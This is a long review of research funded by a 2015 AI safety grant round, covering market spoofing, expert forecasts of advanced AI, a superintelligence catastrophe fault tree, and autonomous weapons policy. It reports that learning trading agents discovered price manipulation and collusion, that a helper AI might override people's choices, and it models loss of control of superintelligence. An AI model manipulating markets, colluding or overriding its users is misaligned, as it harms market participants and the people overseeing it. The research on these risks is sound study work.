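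Traders can also protect themselves without changes to the market's rules. One modified learner ignored orders at a chosen price level where spoofers were likely to place theirs. Ignoring the second or third level barely hurt its performance, because most of the useful information was in the best prices. Another adjusted its final price by a random amount, which can correct mistakes in its beliefs, whether or not a spoofer caused them. It generally outperformed the original with or without spoofing, and combining the two changes gave traders higher profits and better protection. These changes look more promising than cloaking because they don't reduce the information available to everyone else.

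### From simulated spoofers to AI traders

Simulation is useful mainly because researchers can run the same market with and without a spoofer, which nobody can do with a real exchange. The results are good evidence that spoofing can work even when traders choose sensibly among the strategies available to them, but they don't establish how much damage it does in practice. The simulated spoofer reacts instantly, whereas a sudden large sale could leave a real one holding unwanted shares. The model also has only one security, so it cannot show how a panic spreads through the financial system, which the researchers had proposed to study.

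Real data provide some support. A study of the Korea Exchange that Wang and Wellman cite found that spoofers mostly chose volatile shares in small companies. Later, *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang, Wellman and colleagues, 2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in markets with many buy and sell orders.

It is uncertain how much of the spoofing research FLI paid for. Both spoofing papers credit only the US National Science Foundation. In 2016, however, Kumar described the simulations as part of the team's work, and they use the method in the FLI proposal. The grant probably helped start the research, and the 2021 study is best treated as later work.

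Wellman's simulated spoofer follows a fixed script, so it does not test whether an AI system could discover manipulation by itself, which was the original worry. Other researchers have since studied this possibility. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) found that learning algorithms can learn to manipulate the order book unintentionally, through a series of actions that are each harmless on their own, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) studied how to train a trading program to avoid spoofing. In the paper's simulated market, spoofing was profitable and harmed fast traders that relied on the order book.

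In a paper for a European Central Bank forum, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reported that simulated traders trained by reinforcement learning found ways to collude and manipulate prices for profit. Central bankers are therefore paying attention to the danger Wellman described, but this is not evidence that any regulator has used the Michigan model or adopted cloaking.

### Incentives and privacy among many AI systems

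David Parkes of Harvard asked how to design rules under which AI systems with different owners would produce good results for everyone, a problem economists call mechanism design. According to the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, he planned to combine mechanism design with reinforcement learning and protection of private data.

One paper on FLI's list, by Aristide Tossou and Christos Dimitrakakis, closely matches the plan. It concerns the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker must learn which of several options is best while using them. For example, a doctor might try different treatments on successive patients. Each result helps the doctor choose a treatment for the next patient, but these later choices may reveal information about earlier patients' health.

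Differential privacy limits this leakage. Roughly, changing one patient's result can change the probability of any series of later choices by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Tossou and Dimitrakakis described private methods whose total loss from choosing worse treatments grows like 1/ε + log T after T patients, so the extra loss due to privacy does not keep growing with the number of patients. Earlier private methods had losses on the order of (log T)²/ε².

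Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues later studied a "helper AI" that shares a person's goal but has a more accurate model of the world. For example, a driver may underestimate the danger of ice and take a short mountain road too fast. A helper that expects this mistake could choose a longer, safer route, even though the short one would be better for a well-informed driver. This approach complements cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine is uncertain about the person's goal. Like models of human bias, however, it carries the risk that the machine will override people's choices.

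Parkes has continued to work on related problems. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded Matthias Gerstgrasser and Parkes $140,000 to promote cooperation among AI agents. Their project focuses on Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond to it.

### Taxes, automation and the future of work

Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to find the best path for taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy. He wrote in his proposal that automation may leave more people in need of support, but that high taxes discourage the human effort that technological progress depends on.

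This could quickly become serious. For example, if a tax on wages paid each unemployed person half the average wage, and a fraction u of people were unemployed, the tax rate would have to be 0.5u/(1 − u). That is about 6% when u is 10%, 50% when half of people are unemployed, and 100% when two-thirds are.

The conflict is weaker if governments can tax the owners of machines instead of workers, though high taxes on profits may discourage investment. It is also weaker if AI takes over research, since progress then depends less on human effort. Webb proposed to compare these effects over time, which a full answer would require.

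FLI lists no publication from the project, so there is no sign that Webb completed this analysis. Webb later became known for a study of which occupations AI is most likely to affect, based on similarities between the wording of patents and job descriptions. FLI's support for that study is unconfirmed, and the study did not address which tax policy is best. The 80,000 Hours interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* introduces Webb as an economist of DeepMind, the British government and Stanford, so the subject of the grant remained part of Webb's career.

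Moshe Vardi of Rice University received a grant for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. He planned to bring technologists, economists and other scholars together with policymakers in Washington in spring 2017, with the Computing Research Association as sponsor. He hoped to put the issue on the national agenda and to counter alarmist news coverage. FLI's web page describes only the plan and contains no evidence that the summit influenced policy.

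## Expert surveys and forecasts of advanced AI

Four of the 2015 projects tried to estimate when advanced AI might arrive, what could go wrong and which precautions to take first. Katja Grace of MIRI received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a website that publishes research on such questions. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and a smaller one from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

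AI Impacts' best-known work is a survey of machine learning researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked the paper as the 16th most discussed article of 2017.

### Who paid for the survey

The paper acknowledges FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, but does not identify any grant. Three FLI grants could have contributed: Grace's, co-author Owain Evans's, and the one for the Oxford–Cambridge policy centre.

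Of the 2015 grants, Grace's is the most likely to have funded the survey. The survey ran in May and June 2016, within the year her grant covered. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) presents it as AI Impacts' work, though it gives the wrong year. But the grant was small and the team offered participants money, so other funders probably paid part of the cost. The survey is not on FLI's web page of publications, but its funding acknowledgement and date make it an output of the 2015 round.

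### How the survey worked

The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to reply. Respondents had fewer citations and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) than a sample of those who did not reply. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's forecast, so these differences probably had little effect on the results.

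The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The term meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible by certain dates.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every date, and then averaged the curves. For example, if one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the combined forecast for 2040 is 50%, although neither researcher believes that. The combined curve reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. It reached 50% after 30 years for people who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had been undergraduates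 in North America.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The team asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 122 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the forecast for occupations should be no later than the forecast for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

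This gap also appears in the plain medians, so the averaging method did not cause it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives medians of 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations among people asked to name a year. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the medians were 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

One possible reason is that the occupations group first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the instructions told them not to consider adoption. The researchers could not establish the cause.

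The form of the question also affected the answers. When asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median respondent said 40 years. When asked for the chance within 40 years, the median respondent said 30%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two forms because they had no evidence about which was more accurate. The date of 2061 therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choices, and quoting it alone makes expert opinion look much more definite than it was.

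### How the forecasts for single tasks turned out

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, for which forecasts are easier to check. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The table compares eight of these forecasts with events up to December 2026.

| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
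| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | Partly met. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but received data directly from the game |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late. A robot that was fast for its time took up to two minutes per garment in 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Early. OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
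| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Early. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Early. GPT-4 earned the top grade in an advanced US history exam in 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |

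In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. AI programming has also advanced far beyond the simple algorithms in the survey. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the top university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

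A forecast that gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2050 is compatible with it happening in 2025, so no single result refutes a forecast. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their 50% dates. Eight selected tasks are too few to test calibration, especially since progress on essays, code and mathematics all came from language models, and one unexpected advance could make those three forecasts wrong together.

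Most forecasts for the following ten years were wrong by five years or less, but the Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25. Researchers also got the order wrong, expecting robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. A government that used the survey to decide which jobs would change first would have planned poorly, even if it had allowed for uncertainty about the dates.

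### The later surveys

Researchers have repeated the main questions several times. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that used a slightly easier milestone, machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023, 15% of those invited.

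| Survey year | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | Not available |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for all occupations was still about 70 years later than the date for all tasks. The form of the question also still affected the answers. Respondents asked to name a year expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities expected it in 34.

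Of the 39 individual tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected two in research mathematics to take longest. They thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. The survey had nearly eight times as many respondents as the first, which reduces random error but would not correct any mistaken belief that most of the field shares.

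Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents were experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that the wording of questions greatly affected the answers, which suggested they were less accurate. They still thought such forecasts were useful alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends. The surveys are probably better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. The share who wanted society to give more priority to safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, while the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

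Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts much more than FLI had. It reports that one grant, for an expert survey, was $345,000, seven times Grace's 2015 award.

### The brain's computing power and sudden jumps

AI Impacts also asked when computers would be powerful enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. It used a supercomputing benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow links through a large network. In the brain, the links are synapses, the connections between nerve cells. AI Impacts assumed that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses and that each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. Multiplying the two gives 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS.

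The best supercomputers of the time already exceeded 20 trillion TEPS, so by the lowest estimate they had matched the brain. Such a comparison is therefore little help in predicting when advanced AI will arrive, because nobody knew what software to run. The proposal describes the estimate as recent work, so the grant did not prompt it, but the grant was meant to fund more research of this kind.

Grace also looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, to judge whether AI might advance without warning, by comparing new advances with the earlier rate of progress. The effectiveness of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years. The first nuclear weapons brought more than eleven further doublings, which would have taken about 6,050 years at a rate of one every 550 years.

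Kumar reports that this was the only case Grace had found of substantially more than a century's progress in one step. High-temperature superconductors jumped ahead by close to a century, and most of the other technologies showed either no jump or one of 10 to 30 years. Grace concluded that large jumps are rare and should not be expected by default. This is a reasonable starting point, but the result depends on what researchers measure.

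### A fault tree for superintelligence

Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, received $100,000 to study how artificial superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. He planned to use fault trees, which engineers developed to analyse failures in systems such as nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The events are connected by AND gates, which require all the events below them to happen, and OR gates, which require only one.

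*AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) lists the main questions in the team's model. The table arranges them in a small tree with three sets of invented probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

| Event | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| People build it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| They lose control of it | 20% | 40% | 70% |
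| Its design is harmful (A) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| It develops harmful behaviour on its own (B) | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Nothing deters it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Catastrophe** | **0.2%** | **3%** | **29%** |

A and B are joined by an OR gate and everything else by AND gates. If A and B are independent, the middle column gives a chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 that at least one of them happens. The chance of catastrophe is then

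0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

One objection is that the inputs are guesses. Every number in the table is plausible, yet the highest total is about 140 times the lowest. Baum acknowledged that data are lacking because computers have never taken over the world, but he thought a model could still organise the scattered evidence and show where people disagree.

This defence is partly right, because comparisons can be more reliable than totals. In the middle column, halving the chance of B lowers the risk from 3% to 1.9%, while preventing A lowers it only to 2.4%. Halving B is also better in the other two columns. The tree is useful even without numbers, since it shows that a reliable deterrent would block both routes to catastrophe. But a tree cannot include a route that nobody has thought of, and the value of each safety measure is also a guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026)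 found that analyses of catastrophic AI risk were still difficult to use directly for setting priorities or limits.

FLI lists two papers for the grant, both written or co-written by Baum's colleague Roman Yampolskiy. One classifies the ways AI could become dangerous, and the other discusses how someone might create a malevolent AI. The promised risk model appeared instead in Barrett and Baum (2016), *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which closely matches the proposal, though FLI's support for it is unconfirmed. The team also planned to expand its 100-page working document into a book.

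### When to do which safety work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, received $119,670 to model how uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive should affect the choice of safety research. Researchers should work directly on existing systems if advanced AI is close, but theory and training new researchers may be more valuable if it is decades away.

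A simple calculation shows why the likeliest scenario need not deserve the most effort. Suppose the chance that advanced AI arrives within ten years is 20%, and the chance that it arrives later is 80%. Work on the early scenario has an 80% chance of being relevant, and 100 people will do it. Work done now on the later scenario has only a 20% chance of being relevant, because people are bad at foreseeing distant problems, and 1,000 people will eventually contribute. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the total number, then

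- early scenario: 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016
- later scenario: 0.8 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.00016

An extra researcher is therefore ten times as valuable in the early scenario, although that scenario is a quarter as likely. An extra researcher could be more valuable in the later scenario if work done now made all 1,000 later researchers more productive.

The project proposed to estimate such quantities, including people's "near-sightedness", from historical predictions and expert opinion. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a workshop and three outlines for the Oxford centre's research agenda, but no publications. In slides from January 2017, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described the talk's focus as "framing, not answers". The project therefore seems to have clarified the choice without producing the promised recommendations.

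Kumar's article gives the example of researchers spending years making neural networks safe, when advanced AI might turn out to use a different design. As of 2026, the leading systems are still neural networks.

### Complexity theory and superhuman AI

Bart Selman of Cornell received $24,950 to study whether complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, could predict how fast AI would move beyond human ability. A program that has to check every combination of n yes-or-no choices must check 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. If intelligence depended on solving problems like this, much faster hardware would make AI only slightly more capable.

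The limits from complexity theory usually describe the worst case, and real problems are often easier. In *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar 2016), Selman said that the best reasoning programs had gone from combining a few hundred facts to combining millions in about 25 years. Researchers therefore cannot use these limits to rule out rapid progress unless they also know which kinds of cases matter in practice.

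By January 2017 the project had turned to whether people could understand the reasoning of much more capable machines. In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017) suggested that people often could. Earlier work had shown that a few dozen key variables can explain the solution to a problem with millions of variables, and a machine could point out the key ones.

Selman and colleagues' test case was an 8-gigabyte computer proof about sequences of +1s and −1s. The problem involves running totals of every term, every second term, every third term and so on. The longest sequence that keeps all these totals between −2 and 2 has 1,160 terms. They conjectured that a proof people could follow probably exists. Terence Tao had already proved in 2015, by conventional mathematics, that no infinite sequence can keep such totals within any fixed limit, but his proof does not give this maximum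 length.

Kumar's page lists workshops but no publications for Selman's grant, and the slides do not predict how quickly AI will become superhuman.

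## Policy analysis: autonomous weapons, liability, research ethics and AI strategy

In 2014, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. For her project, Heather Roff studied what control people would still need over such a weapon. She was by then at Arizona State University, and worked with Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons.

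### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Richard Moyes, of Article 36, wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for CCW delegates in April 2016. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It names the FLI grant, so it is an output of the round even though neither of FLI's annual lists includes it.

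They proposed four conditions for human control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Particular people are accountable for what happens.

These conditions apply at three stages. Before a conflict, designers have to build control into the weapon, and armies have to train people to use it. Armies also need rules about where to use it, because a weapon that behaves predictably in an empty desert may not in a town.

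During an attack, a commander has to weigh the likely result against the risk of unwanted harm. This becomes harder as the search area grows and the weapon operates for longer. As an invented example, suppose a weapon circles overhead looking for military radars, and something harmless that it would mistake for one appears in each square kilometre once every 1,000 hours. If the weapon searches one square kilometre for half an hour, the expected number of false targets is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, the expected number is 100 × 10/1,000 = 1. The commander has much less control in the second case, even though the weapon is the same.

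Roff and Moyes wanted a person to judge each attack separately. They based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. A weapon would need a new human order before each attack, so a general's order to begin a campaign would not be enough.

This argument depends on what counts as an attack. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and the law does not specify how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. A government could call a week-long search of a whole province a single attack and claim that one decision covered it. Because of this danger, Roff and Moyes thought a promise to obey existing law was not enough, but they did not say where the limit should be.

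Someone must be responsible for an attack. Roff and Moyes argued that assigning responsibility is easier if the law treats a weapon as a tool, because existing rules already make commanders answerable for what they control. Roff had also compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after such an animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty.

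Militaries often promise to keep a "human in the loop". In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), an interview with Roff and Peter Asaro, Roff called this phrase unhelpful because the loop could be the short time between pulling a trigger and hitting a target, or the whole process by which many officers choose and check targets. Roff preferred to ask what task the weapon receives and how much its commander knows when assigning it.

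Roff's second paper for the project, released in December 2016, drew a stricter conclusion. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), Roff argued that weapons capable of learning would be unacceptable because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects.

### A dataset of existing weapons

Diplomats at the early CCW meetings kept citing the same two or three examples, such as the Israeli Harpy, which made it seem there was little else to worry about. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more information about weapons already in use, and Roff set out to provide it.

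Roff used public information about weapons from the five largest arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. The dataset covers deployed systems made by each country's biggest manufacturers, plus some labelled as still in development. In the interview, Roff put the total at about 250. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) gives 284, while the slides *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) give 256 "to date". The figures may come from different versions of the dataset.

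Roff coded each system on about 20 variables. Most of the main ones are 1 if the system has a capability and 0 if not. Weighted sums of these variables produce three indices, each with a maximum of 1.

| Index | Main capabilities |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, navigating, homing in on a target, staying in an area |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling images apart, ranking targets, acquiring them |
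| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information, setting goals, changing goals, learning |

If the four mobility capabilities counted equally, for example, a missile that can move, navigate and home in on a target but cannot wait in an area would score 0.75 for self-mobility.

Conn reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but that few, if any, were capable of self-determination. Many were decades old, and armies had upgraded them part by part. Homing, for instance, dates from the Second World War, when navies used torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. Roff concluded that autonomy is a matter of degree and grows out of ordinary automation. The newest developments were mainly in communication and target identification. Roff expected future weapons to receive more tasks and vaguer ones.

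These findings help counter the idea that autonomous weapons will arrive suddenly as a new kind of machine. But a low score for self-determination does not mean that a person approves each shot, because the decision to engage is only one of the five capabilities it covers. If all five counted equally, a weapon that decided by itself when to fire but had none of the other four capabilities would score just 0.2.

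Coding a capability as 0 or 1 also hides how well it works. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, an article about the study, gives the example of the Buk missile launcher, which is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling a military transport from an airliner. Another limitation is that the study leaves out Israel, which makes the Harpy, one of the few deployed weapons that delegates already regarded as autonomous.

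The project delivered the free dataset it had promised. Arizona State University put it online by December 2016, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots offers it as a spreadsheet, alongside the April paper, on its page for *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose arms sales figures Roff had used, published its own dataset in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017).

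### The UN talks up to November 2026

The term "meaningful human control" is older than the grant. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it and cites the group's briefings for CCW meetings in November 2013 and May 2014. Several governments had adopted the idea before the project began, and campaigners also used it independently of the project. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control.

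The project defined the term more fully and presented it to officials. During 2016, Roff and Moyes spoke at expert meetings of the Red Cross and the CCW, and at an event hosted by Canada during the CCW's review conference in December. That conference set up a formal group of government experts to continue the talks.

In 2023, CCW members asked the group to agree on elements of a possible international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, prepared a draft and revised it repeatedly. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported that position a year later.

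The draft required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, as Roff and Moyes had proposed, and required people to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. US and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of both requirements on the last day of the group's final session, in September 2026, according to a Xinhua report by Tan Jingjing (2026) that cited the *Washington Post*. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

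The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty perspective, reports that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". In the early hours of November 21, the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The agreed text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

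News organisations described this outcome differently. The headline of Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasised the agreement to continue talks, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that efforts to set rules had stalled. Both accounts are accurate, since the talks will continue but the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called the outcome an "empty agreement".

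The United States is also revising its own rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. According to Tan, the 2023 version contains several provisions similar to those removed from the UN draft, and the government had not published a new one by late September. US opposition in Geneva may therefore partly reflect a wish to keep such rules under national control.

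Critics often object that the term "meaningful human control" is too vague, since the supporters and opponents of a weapon can both claim that it meets the standard. Roff and Moyes replied that the vagueness has a purpose. Most governments accept that some human control is necessary, and the word "meaningful" shows that they still have to decide how much. Article 36 (2016) likewise presented the term as a way to structure the debate.

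This is a good defence of the term as a starting point for talks, but it does not justify leaving the term undefined in a treaty, because commanders have to know what the treaty forbids. The four conditions help, but someone must still decide how much predictability is enough, and Roff and Moyes accepted that this would be a political choice. In the dispute of September 2026, two major military powers worked to remove the conditions, which suggests that the conditions have substance. But a state may also oppose a term because it cannot tell how others will interpret it.

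The shared wording is weak evidence of the project's influence, because engineers and lawyers commonly use "predictable" and "reliable" about weapons, and Article 36 was involved in the talks before and after the grant. The project probably helped turn a slogan into a list of requirements that diplomats could discuss, but the campaigners who introduced the term deserve most of the credit for its place in the talks.

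### The liability problem

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, studied who should be responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. In the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, Asaro wrote that responsibility is hard to assign because the people who build or use the system may be unable to predict what it will do, and the system is not a legal person whom a court could hold liable.

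Suppose the same fault in an image-recognition program makes a self-driving car hit a cyclist and makes an autonomous weapon fire on a bus full of civilians. Nobody intended either result. The cyclist's family can sue the car's manufacturer. If correcting the fault would cost $10 million and leaving it would lead to 20 successful claims of $1 million each, the manufacturer saves money by correcting it.

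The families of the bus passengers have no comparable claim. In the interview with Roff, Asaro pointed out that international law gives victims of bombs and missiles no way to sue the manufacturer. The weapon's maker therefore saves $10 million by not fixing the fault, unless its military customers insist on a fix. The commander is also unlikely to face punishment, since a war crimes conviction generally requires intent, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

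One solution is strict liability, which would make whoever deployed the weapon responsible for everything it did, regardless of intent. Asaro doubted that this would work, because courts do not usually hold people responsible for events they could not have foreseen. Roff added that the law of armed conflict has no equivalent of a civil claim for negligence. A state can owe compensation when its forces break the laws of war, but victims can rarely enforce that obligation themselves.

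Accidental killings that send no one to prison also happen with ordinary weapons, so the problem did not begin with autonomy. Asaro cited a US test in the 1980s in which a Harpoon missile locked on to a merchant ship and killed people aboard. The greater worry was that a large fleet of autonomous weapons could carry out atrocities and the people who sent them could blame the machines. This is a strong reason to require a human to decide on each attack, so that someone responsible is identified in advance.

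The car case is easier, though a company accused of negligence could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its learning system would do. Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness but usually still has to show that the car was defective. In 2024 the European Union revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, and to make defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. There is no evidence that the revision came from Asaro's work.

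In his proposal, Asaro promised a book with recommendations for policymakers. He presented a paper on the liability problem at a symposium at Stanford in March 2016, but does not appear to have published the book. The paper mainly sets out the problem and the concepts needed to solve it, so the recommendations are the largest missing part of the project.

### Codes of ethics and the Hastings Center workshops

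Michael Wooldridge's grant at Oxford was to develop a code of ethics for AI research. The philosopher Paula Boddington did much of the work and published its main result, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017. The book examines how to write such a code, what to learn from older professions and which mistakes to avoid, but it does not offer a finished code.

Older professional codes, such as medicine's, are hard to copy in AI research. A doctor has a duty to an identifiable patient, and a professional body can revoke the licence of one who breaks the rules. An AI researcher may never meet the people a system affects, needs no licence, and often works for a company that decides how to use the results. Professional codes also assume that a responsible person made each decision, but AI can make it less clear who did.

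Organisations soon produced many codes anyway. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues found 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI, but that count doesn't show whether they affected behaviour. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical decisions, and found that showing them the code of a leading computing society made no noticeable difference. Although the study tested only a brief reading of one code, without training or penalties, it supports Boddington's decision to study how codes work before writing another.

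Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 to bring together specialists who often did not know of one another's work. The Hastings Center, a research institute for bioethics, planned three workshops for engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others. According to the proposal, the project would lead to a comprehensive plan for keeping autonomous systems safe and controllable, a special report and two public symposia.

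The project's final recommendations, published in 2018, favoured "agile" governance. Because legislation is slow, Wallach wanted a coordinating body to monitor new technology, identify gaps in the rules and encourage companies, professional societies and governments to fill them. The body would have no power to compel anyone. Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant had already proposed similar coordinating committees in 2015. The project's workshops also led to plans for an international congress on AI governance in Prague in 2020, which the pandemic disrupted.

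### The Oxford–Cambridge centre and the argument about openness

The round's largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for strategic AI research, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom said the centre would focus on AI's long-term impact, the strategic consequences of systems that exceed human abilities, and the policies that could best reduce the risks.

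Apart from the work on safely interruptible agents, the centre's best-known early output is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report published in *Global Policy* in 2017. Bostrom argued that whether AI developers should share their work depends on what they share and whose interests count.

In the short term, Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial. One company's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so free access spreads the benefits quickly. Sharing might weaken the incentive to invest, but companies also have reasons to publish, such as attracting good researchers, who want to work where they can publish.

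The long-term effects of openness are harder to judge. Openness probably speeds up AI development, and a gain of even a few years could matter a great deal to people alive today, many of whom might benefit from medical advances. But a short delay matters little to someone who cares equally about all future generations, compared with even a small reduction in the risk of a permanent disaster.

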